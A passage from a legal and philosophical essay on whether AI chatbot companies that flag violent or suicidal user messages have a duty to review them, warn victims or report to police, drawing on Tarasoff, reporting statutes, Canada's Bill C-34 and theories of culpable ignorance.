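When the Tarasoff case came before the Californian judges thirteen years earlier, they had to decide only whether the victim's parents could sue, so they took the parents' account as true. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar needed observation in a mental hospital, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff.

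Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered the copies and Moore's notes destroyed, and told staff to take no action to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share a flat with him near her home, and he killed her in October after she returned.

The therapists had already notified the police, which is the action the fixed-action claim most often prescribes. The majority still ruled that Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists for failing to use reasonable care to protect her. One of the judges, Stanley Mosk, agreed that the case could go ahead but doubted that the law should require more than notifying the police.

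The majority said reasonable care might involve "one or more of various steps", depending on the case. A therapist might have to warn the intended victim or someone likely to pass on the warning, notify the police, or do whatever else was reasonably necessary. The judges also declined to adopt a fixed rule for victims whose names the therapist does not know. They said it would sometimes be unreasonable to expect a therapist to question a patient or investigate, but that at other times "a moment's reflection" would reveal who was in danger.

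The police officers had heard from Moore that Poddar was dangerous, and they had met him. But the judges held that the officers had no duty to warn anyone, because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff. The therapists, who had been told of the same danger, did have a legal duty to act on it. This supports the view that knowledge alone does not create a duty, at least in law.

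The contrast is less convincing morally. The officers had more power than the therapists to watch Poddar or visit the family, and they had released him. Many people would say the officers owed Tarasoff a warning at least as much as Moore did. A special relationship may be a convenient way for judges to limit who can sue but a poor guide to who should act. The majority came close to admitting this when they wrote that legal duties are not "discoverable facts of nature" but conclusions about when to impose liability. They also left open whether foreseeable harm could be enough to create a duty without any relationship.

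The argument for including therapists relied on precedent. Doctors already had to use reasonable care to protect other people from a patient's contagious disease, including people they had never met. Hospitals had to take care that a patient did not endanger others. In both examples, the doctor or hospital is responsible for the patient's treatment and has some influence over the danger. A company also has some influence over a user, since it can close an account, but it isn't treating anyone.

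The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than they are right. The majority replied that a therapist needs only the skill usual in the profession, and that hindsight does not prove negligence. They accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary and called this "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save. They also stressed that a warning, unlike commitment to hospital, does not take away the patient's liberty. They thought a mistaken warning did little enough harm that an uncertain prediction could meet the action threshold.

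Judge William Clark, dissenting, thought the harm would be much greater. Patients in therapy often talk about violence, and very few of them commit it. He argued that if therapists had to report such talk, some patients would stay away, others would hide their thoughts, and therapists who feared lawsuits would commit harmless people to hospital. Clark expected the ruling to increase violence overall, because people who might have become safer through treatment would no longer get it. The majority called similar predictions speculative, and researchers have since tried to measure the effects of duty-to-warn laws.

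Clark cited a study of 989 patients whom psychiatrists considered too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a U.S. Supreme Court ruling, the authorities moved them to ordinary hospitals. Within a year, only seven had done or threatened anything serious enough to send them back. That is 0.7%, close to the share of correct flags in the school example. But more than half of these patients had agreed to stay in hospital, where staff could have prevented some violence, so the figure may understate the psychiatrists' accuracy.

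Mosk's objection was narrower. He accepted a duty to warn based on actual knowledge, where a therapist has predicted violence, but not on constructive knowledge, where the therapist should have predicted it by the standards of the profession. Because predictions of violence are so unreliable, he asked what those standards could be and wrote that the majority had entered "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

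Moore also argued that he had been obliged to obey Powelson. The parents answered that his duty to people in danger came first. The majority did not resolve this, because the parents had not given the date or exact terms of Powelson's order in their complaints. The case therefore does not settle whether a reviewer must obey a manager who tells her to close the file on a frightening conversation.

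### Whether monitoring brings responsibility

Unlike a passer-by who comes across the pond by accident, a company that installs a classifier and hires reviewers has gone looking for danger, and one could argue that it has therefore taken responsibility for what it finds. American tort law has a version of this idea. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in DeShaney that someone who undertakes to provide a service to another person can be liable for providing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to offer it.

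The argument from reliance is strongest in an older Californian case that the Tarasoff majority cited. A sheriff promised to warn someone before releasing a dangerous prisoner but failed to do so, and the judges allowed a suit against him over the death of the person he had promised to warn. A promise like this can lead people to lower their guard. The pupils at North School have never heard of the company's classifier and have changed nothing about their lives because of it, so the company's responsibility to them has to rest on something other than reliance.

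Lawyers are now using the same theory against AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, claims negligent undertaking as well as several counts of defective design and failure to warn. A complaint contains one side's allegations, so it shows only that the plaintiff's lawyers think the theory is worth arguing.

Samaritans Radar is a useful test of how far this responsibility extends. The British suicide prevention charity Samaritans released the app in 2014 to scan tweets for phrases that might indicate distress. Subscribers received an email when it found such a phrase in a tweet by someone they followed. The people whose tweets it scanned had not signed up for anything. The charity withdrew the app after complaints about privacy.

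The charity had invited its subscribers to rely on the software, so it owed them careful design and sensible advice on how to respond to an alert. A subscriber who asked for alerts about her friends also took on some responsibility. If she deleted an alert about a close friend without reading it, she would be more at fault than someone who had never signed up and missed the tweet. But she could accept this responsibility and still not know whether to send a message, visit, or call an ambulance.

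It didn't give her any standing either. A person can follow someone on Twitter to bully them, and an email saying that the victim is at a low point could put them in more danger. The charity's alert could not make a hostile subscriber a suitable rescuer. This is a problem for the idea that monitoring settles the matter, because those who monitor may acquire a duty to deal with what they find without the authority to do much about it.

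Someone who stops monitoring is probably still responsible for alerts the system has already produced and for giving subscribers fair notice that no more will come. A permanent responsibility for everything the monitor might have found would have made it wrong for the charity to switch the app off, however much harm the app was doing, which seems implausible. Rehnquist made a similar point about Joshua when he denied that a state becomes a person's permanent guarantor by once offering him shelter, although in Joshua's case the department was still receiving reports.

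A company's duty also depends on what it undertakes when it monitors. By monitoring, it takes on the job of handling flags, which is less than promising to call the police about them. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) takes a similar position on OpenAI's decision not to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. He opposes a duty to report and argues that we should judge the company on its processes and on whether it followed them.

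The weakness of this approach is that a company writes its own processes. It could adopt a policy of scanning every message and reviewing none of the flags, and then follow that policy perfectly. The responsibility has to include some standard the company did not choose, such as the reasonable care the Tarasoff majority required. But a standard that is too demanding gives companies another reason not to look for risks.

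### Extending Tarasoff to AI companies

The debate about whether makers of AI products should have a Tarasoff duty began before the recent shootings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* (2022), a post on an American law blog, responds to an article proposing the duty for companies that market AI psychotherapy apps. The post accepts that a court could plausibly impose this duty, since judges created the one for human therapists, but it is sceptical of Tarasoff itself. It asks where such duties would stop, since a car might then have to report a driver who seems drunk, and a smart speaker might have to report someone whose questions suggest a plan to hurt somebody.

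For general-purpose chatbots, the most obvious legal obstacle is the requirement of a special relationship. According to TechCentral.ie, Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, says that under current law a chatbot does not have the relationship with a user that a therapist has with a patient. This makes it difficult to hold companies like OpenAI liable for failing to alert the police.

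Choi's point is about current law, but judges have extended the list of special relationships before, in Tarasoff. Whether they should extend it again depends on what made the therapist's relationship with the patient special. One possibility is that patients confide things they tell nobody else, and some users have a similar relationship with a chatbot. Another is that the therapist had accepted responsibility for the patient's care. Most users, such as someone who asks for recipes and once types something alarming, don't have that kind of relationship with a chatbot, though an app sold as therapy comes much closer.

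In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior makes the main case for extending the duty. She argues that it suits anyone who has special knowledge of a serious danger posed by a person for whom they bear a particular responsibility. She thinks it would fit AI companies better than therapists in one respect, because therapists must break a strict duty of confidentiality to warn a victim, while AI companies have much weaker confidentiality rules.

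Weak privacy laws make the duty easier to impose, but they don't justify it. They may be a gap in the law, and Lior herself notes that critics describe them that way. Users may also have told a chatbot things on the assumption that nobody would read them. Their interest in privacy still counts when a company decides whether to report them, even if no statute protects it.

Lior acknowledges that predicting violence is hard even for clinicians, that a company has millions of users where a therapist has dozens of patients, and that many violent messages name no victim. She therefore limits the duty to flags that people have reviewed, and adds that the duty could begin with the most serious and credible threats. A company might fulfil it by restricting the account or alerting the authorities. For users who may harm themselves, she suggests that even adults could name an emergency contact in advance.

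Lior's proposal is much closer to the protection claim than to the fixed-action claim. It still needs a credibility threshold, since reviewers will clear many of the flags they read. Lior leaves it to the courts to develop standards for how specific a threat must be.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out in the same TechCentral.ie report that therapists are licensed, trained to assess threats and held to strict legal standards, while AI companies lack both the expertise and the professional accountability. She also warns that biased training data could lead monitoring software to flag members of minority groups more often than others.

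Companies could answer part of this objection by hiring clinicians, but the problem of accountability is harder to solve. The Tarasoff majority measured a therapist's judgement against the standards of the profession. People who review chatbot conversations have no established profession whose standards a court could use, which makes Mosk's question about which standards apply even more pressing. Courts could adopt his narrower rule and hold a company liable only when its reviewers actually concluded that a user was dangerous. That would be fairer to reviewers, but a company could then avoid liability by employing reviewers who never reach that conclusion.

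Even skilled reviewers may lack the information they need. In the CIGI commentary, Robert Diab notes that doctors and police officers often know a person's history, while an AI company usually has only the conversation. Fazl Barez, an Oxford AI safety researcher cited by TechCentral.ie, argues that companies can identify a credible threat only by analysing behaviour across several sessions. If he is right, a company can become more accurate only by reading more of what its users write. Every user whose history it searches loses some privacy, including the great majority who turn out to be harmless.

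A company may have a duty to act even if no court finds a special relationship. In *The Ethics of Social Media*, Howard (2024) argues that social media companies, like everyone else, have a duty to defend people from harm when they can do so without unreasonable burden. He uses this duty to justify removing dangerous posts that a platform becomes aware of. But he thinks this duty of rescue does not require a platform to search for such posts, just as someone who must help a drowning child they come across is not obliged to hire "a network of lifeguards".

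Howard derives that stronger requirement from a duty to avoid complicity. A landlord who knows that a tenant is hiding trafficked children in a flat, and does nothing, is complicit because he provides the flat. Similarly, a platform provides a space where some users will foreseeably do wrong. Howard concludes that it must take reasonable steps to prevent this, including actively looking for wrongful posts. It does not have to eliminate every risk. The owner of a car park can install lights to deter crime, but could rule crime out only by closing the car park, and the public would lose a useful service.

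His argument concerns posts that other people can see, and removing such a post can protect them directly. Deleting a private message about attacking a school would leave the pupils in just as much danger. The complicity argument applies more easily to what the chatbot itself does. If the user asks when the school unlocks its doors, the company has a strong reason to make sure the chatbot doesn't help with the plan.

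The case is harder when the chatbot has already answered. Howard compares rescuing a stranger with rescuing someone from a boulder that you carelessly sent rolling towards them. Your duty is much stricter in the second case, because you helped to create the danger. If the chatbot has told a real attacker how to get into the school, refusing further questions does not take back the information, and the company may have to warn the school even if doing so considerably harms its own interests. But the stricter duty does not improve the evidence, so the reviewer still has to work out whether the person who asked about the doors is planning an attack or writing a novel.

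## Laws that fix the response in advance

A law can take much of that decision away from the reviewer by requiring one particular action for a given kind of finding. In California, a teacher who reasonably suspects that a parent is beating a pupil must phone the authorities, and may not just talk to the parent instead. Such duties look like the fixed-action claim written into law.

### Four duties to report

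| Regime | Trigger | Required action | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child abuse: California's rule for teachers, doctors and other listed professionals | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion, gained through work | Phone call, then a written report | Call at once or as soon as practicable; write within 36 hours | Police, sheriff or county welfare office |
| Child sexual abuse material online: 18 U.S.C. § 2258A | Actual knowledge of facts that show an apparent offence | Report | As soon as reasonably possible | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) |
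| Threats to life: Article 18 of the EU Digital Services Act | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety | Inform the authorities and hand over all relevant information | Promptly | Police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned |
| Suspicious transactions at American banks | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect a crime, usually involving at least $5,000 | Suspicious activity report | 30 days after "initial detection", or 60 if the bank has no suspect | FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit |

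A flag alone triggers none of these duties. Suppose a bank's software highlights a customer who has deposited $9,500 in cash three days running, just below the $10,000 threshold for automatic reporting. He may be hiding money, or he may own a restaurant with steady takings. Under guidance for American bank examiners, the deadline for reporting suspicious activity runs from "initial detection", which is when the bank has looked into the matter and knows or has reason to suspect that something is wrong. A software alert does not count as initial detection, because many legitimate transactions look odd.

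The American rule on abuse material does not require companies to search for it. A provider must report an apparent offence, but if the facts only indicate that someone may be planning one, the provider "may" report. One reason could be that an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, so a provider that has identified one has much less left to infer than it would with a message about attacking a school.

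Article 18 comes closest to the school case. If it applied to the chat service, a reviewer who suspected a planned attack would have to make sure the police were told, and warning the school would not be enough. The article sets no probability threshold for suspicion, so it doesn't settle whether a one-in-four chance counts. It also covers only hosting services, which store information at a user's request, and it isn't clear that a chatbot is one.

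### Whether these laws refute the argument

Suppose a teacher and a neighbour see the same bruise on a child and both suspect abuse. In California, the teacher must report it, while the neighbour can choose whether to. Since they detected the same thing, the difference in their legal duties must come from the rule and the teacher's job.

Anyone who is fairly sure that a child is being beaten has a moral duty to do something about it. An opponent could therefore argue that the neighbour is morally obliged to report too, and that the legislature merely wrote down part of an existing duty. But the law also adds details that the moral duty doesn't settle, such as that a written report is due within 36 hours and that it should go to a county office and not to the child's doctor. Once the law has set these details, people have a moral reason to follow them, because the county has hired staff to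 take the calls and other adults assume that someone is making them.

A better objection is that this defence makes the argument trivial. Every duty depends on a norm as well as a fact. Even seeing a child drowning creates a duty only because we ought to save drowning children. If that is all the argument means, nobody needs to disagree with it. To be worth defending, it has to mean that no general moral principle requires the same action in response to risk signals as different as a bruise, a bank deposit and a violent message. Statutes neither refute nor prove that claim.

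Someone who wants AI companies to call the police could therefore accept the whole argument and campaign for a statute, on the grounds that a fixed response will sometimes be wrong in an individual case but will do better overall than leaving each company to decide. Whether it would do better depends largely on how such rules work in practice.

All four regimes require the observer to tell somebody else. The teacher doesn't have to remove the child from the home, and the bank doesn't have to close the account. The agency that receives the report decides what to do, which is the hardest part of the judgement. This is sensible if the agency knows more than the observer and has time to read the reports.

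### The case for a fixed trigger

The law can protect people from pressure to keep quiet. California places the duty to report child abuse on the individual employee, and a supervisor may not block a report or punish an employee for making one. Under a similar law, the reviewer who can't reach her manager on a Sunday night would know what to do. A teacher can also truthfully tell an angry parent that the law required her to report.

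Discretion is particularly dangerous when whoever exercises it gains from silence. A bank may not want to lose a rich customer, and a chat company may not want the public to learn what people discuss with its product. A doctor may also find it harder to suspect a father whose family she has known for years than a stranger who tells the same story, but a fixed rule should require the same response to both.

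Permission to act can fail to prompt action, even in an emergency that anyone could recognise. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of who may halt dangerous systems, describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to pull him free, but none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator. One case proves little, and the riders may not have noticed the button, but it is consistent with the worry that people who are allowed but not required to act will leave it to others.

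Fixed triggers can also bring together signs that are weak evidence separately. Suppose 1 child in 1,000 is suffering serious abuse. A teacher notices one sign and a doctor notices another, and each sign is 20 times as common among abused children as among other children. Either sign alone raises the probability of abuse to about 2%. If the signs are independent, together they raise it to about 29%. If the teacher and the doctor each waited for a 10% probability before reporting, neither would report. Better judgment would not help them, because neither knows what the other saw, but an agency that received both reports could combine the evidence.

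This argument is strongest when many observers each see only weak signs. It is less persuasive for a chat company that already has the whole conversation, unless police or the school have other relevant information.

### What happened under mandatory duties

A rule can specify an action exactly and leave its trigger vague. Pennsylvania paediatricians must report child abuse when they have reasonable suspicion of it. For *Reasonable Suspicion* (2005), Levi and Brown asked 1,249 of them how likely abuse would have to be before a doctor's suspicion was reasonable.

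| Probability of abuse needed for "reasonable suspicion" | Share of paediatricians |
| --- | --- |
| 10–35% | 35% |
| 40–50% | 25% |
| 60–70% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 15% |

If every one of these doctors thought a child was 50% likely to be a victim of abuse, about 60% of them would have to report it by their own answers, and 40% would not. Levi and Brown also asked how high abuse would have to rank on a doctor's list of possible explanations for an injury. About 12% said first or second, while 47% said anywhere from fifth to tenth was enough. The two answers were inconsistent for 85% of the doctors, since an explanation ranked fifth can hardly be 60% likely.

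That inconsistency suggests that the doctors had no settled threshold, but also that they were bad at putting their threshold into numbers. Doctors who gave very different percentages might still agree about an actual child. The survey is still a serious problem for the claim that fixed duties treat people evenly. A law requiring AI companies to report "credible" threats would probably meet the same difficulty, and its reviewers would have less training than paediatricians.

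A mandatory duty may also change what people are willing to say. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) tested this using the laws that followed the Tarasoff ruling. American states adopted these laws at different times, and only some made warnings mandatory. Edwards compared how states' homicide rates changed as the laws took effect, allowing for lasting differences between states. He estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%. His suggested explanations resemble Judge Clark's predictions in Tarasoff, but he adds that therapists may avoid dangerous patients.

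The study is the best-known attempt to measure this effect, but it can't show that those explanations are right because it has no records of what patients told therapists. States also did not adopt the laws at random, and homicide rose and fell sharply in these decades for reasons unrelated to therapy, which may have affected some states more than others. The estimate is also surprisingly large. If people who might otherwise have confided in a therapist commit one homicide in ten, a 5% rise in all homicides means theirs rose by half. The result is a reason to take Clark's worry seriously, but not to assume that a reporting duty for chatbots would have an effect of the same size.

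Reports can also overwhelm the people who receive them. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed police, technology companies and others about the CyberTipline, the system through which NCMEC collects reports of abuse material. Officers had far more reports than they could investigate and struggled to tell which mattered most. Two reports could each describe a person uploading one illegal image, but an investigation might find a child in immediate danger in one case and nothing further in the other.

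Many reports lacked useful information, including about the uploader. Others concerned images that people had shared widely out of outrage or as a bad joke. Companies did not always say whether an employee had looked at a file, which matters because American police may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed. A company could thus comply with the law by sending a nearly useless report.

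The REPORT Act, which Congress passed in 2024, extended the time companies must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year, giving police longer to follow up. It also widened the duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement, and raised the fines for failing to report. Reports to NCMEC fell from about 36 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies were allowed to combine reports about the same viral incident. NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024. Fewer duplicates should make reports easier to sort, but larger fines still give a cautious company a reason to report when in doubt.

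These difficulties don't make the duty to report abuse material a mistake. Some reports lead police to children in danger, and few people would want companies to keep quiet about such images. The difficulties would be worse for violent threats, because companies can often match an abuse image against a database of known images but have no such database for checking whether someone who threatens to kill means it.

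### Laws that require a protocol

According to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, nearly a dozen American states now require chatbot operators to detect conversations about suicide and self-harm and connect users with crisis services. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for these conversations, and Oregon's SB 1546 is similar. California and Oregon are among the states that let private individuals sue.

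These laws require a modest first response, referral to a crisis line, and leave most other decisions to the company. Hanson notes that none sets a threshold for ending a conversation. The laws therefore combine a procedural responsibility with a small protective duty. That combination is easy to defend because a mistaken referral does little harm. A user who is only writing a sad poem can ignore the phone number.

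The operator still has to decide when someone has expressed a suicidal thought. Several states require "evidence-based methods" for this, but Hanson knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings. Chatbots often miss indirect disclosures. Hanson describes one that treated a user's remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and mentioned no crisis service. Connecticut instead calls for "clinical best practices and expertise", which may be no clearer. Oregon's law extends detection to intent to self-harm, so an operator may have to infer a user's state of mind from indirect signs. Hanson warns that such inferences can count as protected health data under privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut, so an operator that tries hard to comply with a detection law could have trouble with a privacy law.

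Most of these laws also require operators to disclose how many referrals they make. That number is hard to interpret, because a low count may mean either that few users were in danger or that the software missed most of those who were. A high count may include many people who didn't need help.

A referral also doesn't necessarily protect the user. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes the suit that the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought against OpenAI after he died by suicide. The family alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, some with over 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family replies that those messages were easy to get past. A court has yet to establish the facts, but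 the two accounts are compatible. If both are true, ChatGPT would have met a rule requiring only a referral more than 100 times. A good protocol would have to specify what happens when the first referral doesn't work.

### Reports about dangerous AI systems

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, apply to dangers from the system itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but would not normally include a user's plan to attack a school.

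The developer has a definite duty with a deadline. The Office must review the developers' reports, but the Act does not specify what it must do if a report describes a system that is still dangerous. Perez finds the same pattern across American state AI laws, which impose duties to report, assess or disclose but do not grant powers to stop a system. Of the 40 AI governance instruments he examined from the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully set out how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again.

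The American government has stopped access to two AI models without a law that fixed the response in advance. In June 2026 it used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. An agency that learns of a danger can sometimes use a power from another area of law, but the result may be much broader than it intended.

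Perez also had two language models classify reports of about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Published incidents are not representative, because a system that someone stops quickly may never make the news. But the finding suggests that an extra report would often have gone to somebody without the authority or means to act on it.

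Incident reporting is useful even when it doesn't stop the reported system, because a regulator that sees the same failure at three companies can warn a fourth. A report filed within 15 days may be soon enough for that warning, but it can't protect anyone the system harms before the report is filed.

### Proposals to make AI companies report threats

As Nhando describes them, the main American federal bills on chatbots as of December 2026 would not make a company tell the police about a violent user. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved in April, would require age checks and bar minors from companion chatbots. The CHATBOT Act centres on parental controls and consent. On 3 December, ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported that a coalition of state and local prosecutors was urging companies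 to do more to keep people from planning gun violence with their products, but this request creates no duty to report.

Canada has come closer to such a law, because the Tumbler Ridge shooting led British Columbia to call for a national reporting threshold. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) advised federal ministers against starting with mandatory reports. They argued that such reports intrude on private conversations and come only when harm is already close, whereas regulating a product's design could prevent some of the danger earlier. But they thought the trade-off between safety and over-enforcement "cannot be a company's unilateral call", so they proposed that a regulator oversee the companies' thresholds.

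Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could require reports, but she considers reporting every suspicion "just not workable" (Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). In a report on 620 CKRM, she added that a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI says it already had. If so, the law would mainly add penalties and outside scrutiny, and a company that misjudged a threat under its own policy could misjudge it again under the law.

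Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. Section 51 of the first-reading text would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. The required response does not include a report to the police. The crisis service would have to suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human being.

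Section 51 would apply to a student who announced that he would attack North School on Monday, but not to a pupil who reported a classmate's plan. She has expressed no intention of her own, even though her message might be the more useful warning. A novelist writing a violent scene has expressed no intention either, but the software would have to distinguish his fiction from a real threat to avoid interrupting him. According to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, the bill does not require operators to search for harmful content, but a chatbot can hardly interrupt people who express violent intentions unless something checks what they type. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* predicts that the law will reach general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as companions, so this checking could cover a very large number of ordinary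 conversations.

Section 58 of the bill requires an operator to tell a new regulator what criteria and processes it uses, "if any", to decide whether to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The operator must also report how many notifications it made and which agencies received them. Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could satisfy this section by admitting that it has none. But the operator must publish most of its plan, which might embarrass such a company into adopting some. These disclosure rules are close to what Geist had asked for when he opposed mandatory police reports and called for greater transparency.

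The bill's rules for social media are firmer. When an operator has reasonable grounds to suspect that content sexually victimises a child, or is an intimate image shared without consent, section 43 gives it 24 hours to make the content inaccessible. The person who posted it can then object, and the operator must decide whether it has reasonable grounds to *believe* that the content is what it suspected. Either side can ask for that decision to be reconsidered. Acting quickly on a suspicion and applying a stricter test afterwards works because the operator can restore a post it removed by mistake, whereas it cannot undo a police visit.

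Opinions differ on whether C-34 does too little or too much. According to Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill falls short of the clear national threshold her government wanted. Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for the bill, called a duty to inform the authorities "a different step". He pointed out that OpenAI already had a protocol and blamed "an egregious human error". This is a fair reason to doubt that a law would have prevented the shooting, but a weak reason to let companies set their own thresholds, since the threat of a penalty might make such errors rarer.

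Like the CIGI commentary, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that companies will over-report, and it blames the bill's ambiguous wording and large penalties. Section 58 only partly supports this concern, because it requires a company to describe its practice but doesn't require it to make any referrals. Still, a company that expects the regulator to read its figures after the next attack may prefer to refer too many people rather than too few.

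In September, Sharma also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law already applies to technology companies, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Robert Diab, who wrote the CIGI commentary against mandatory reporting, agreed that no change was necessary. He said C-34 would make cases against AI companies easier to argue by giving the companies defined legal duties.

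The bill was still in committee at the end of November. It passed second reading on 29 October and had hearings on 17 and 19 November, according to *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech* in Rebel News, a partisan outlet that opposes much online regulation. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that Miller would accept "reasonable" amendments, so Parliament could still add a duty to report.

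Section 52 of the Canadian bill would require chatbot operators to take whatever measures later regulations prescribe when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. That wording seems broad enough to include calling the police. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to regulations. One MP defended that choice by claiming that settling them all would take a 1,500-page bill. Whether Canadian companies must report such a threat may therefore depend on regulations that don't exist yet.

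## The case for a procedural responsibility, and the objections

Where no law prescribes a response, the company still has to decide what to do about the school message in its queue. So far, this section has mostly explained why a flag does not determine which action to take. Someone could accept that and conclude that companies may ignore their flags. Ruling out that conclusion requires a separate argument for a procedural responsibility.

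### The duty to find out

Suppose a man presses a button that starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes a common first answer, which is that he is directly to blame only if he was aware that pressing the button would do this. If he wasn't, he may still be indirectly to blame because of his ignorance, for example if he did not bother to read a warning beside the button.

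Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the principle that people who act from ignorance are culpable for what they do only if they are culpable for being ignorant. According to Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate*, Rosen holds that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from a violation of their "procedural epistemic obligations". These are duties to inform oneself, such as a doctor's duty to ask about allergies before prescribing penicillin. They require certain steps, which do not guarantee a true belief. A doctor who asks about allergies has met this duty even if the patient gives the wrong answer.

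Rosen gives the example of a man who wrecks his hotel room while high on a drug. If he is to blame for the damage, it is because he is to blame for taking the drug. A company that left the school message unread, and so warned nobody, is in a similar position. It did not know there was anyone to warn, so it can be blamed only for deciding not to read the message.

This principle concerns when people are to blame, and does not by itself show that a flag creates a duty to look. People don't have to investigate every odd remark they overhear on a bus. The flag matters because it makes looking far more useful. In the invented example, a flagged conversation is roughly 900 times as likely as one picked at random to belong to someone planning an attack. Reading either takes the same time and intrudes on someone's privacy about as much. Also, only the company can read the flagged conversation, because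 nobody else knows the flag exists.

Rosen extends his principle to moral ignorance, which may make it hard to blame the company's managers for the unread queue. Suppose they sincerely believe that what users write is none of their business. On Rosen's view, they are then to blame for the queue only if they are to blame for that belief. He came to think that blame must eventually trace back to akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, and it may be hard to find a moment when any manager did that.

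FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, replies that ignorance can be culpable without akrasia at any point. On his account, people are to blame for their ignorance if they had the ability and opportunity to learn better but failed to because they indulged a vice. Managers who never asked what the flags were for, because they were complacent or because the answer might be expensive, would therefore be at fault. His account seems closer to how companies usually neglect things, without anyone ever deciding to do wrong.

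### Jackson's three drugs

A second reason for the procedural claim comes from a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, which Mason discusses in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Suppose partial relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100, and death −10,000.

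| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −10,000 | −4,950 |
| C | −10,000 | 100 | −4,950 |

Jill should clearly prescribe drug A to her patient, even though she is certain that it is not the best drug for him. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the right act is whichever one would in fact turn out best, because on that view Jill knows she is doing wrong. Holly Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* examines a rival view, on which obligations depend on the evidence. W. D. Ross held the objective view in 1930, but Mason notes that by 1939 H. A. Prichard had persuaded him that rightness is subjective.

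If Jill could run a perfect test to identify the cure, her expected result would rise from 80 to 100, so the test would be worth running if its drawbacks amounted to less than 20. If the test is instead right with probability q, following it has an expected value of 100q − 10,000(1 − q), which exceeds the 80 she expects from A only if q is above about 99.8%. Following a test that is right 99% of the time would be slightly worse than giving no treatment. Jill should prescribe A whatever such a test shows, so she has no reason to run it.

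The duty to assess therefore lasts only as long as something the reviewer might find could change what the company does. After that she should stop reading, because she would be intruding on the user without any benefit.

The school message has the same structure as Jill's choice. The next table uses the earlier figures for a flag that a reviewer has confirmed. There is a 26% chance that the user is planning an attack, and the consequences are grave if the company refers a harmless user to the police.

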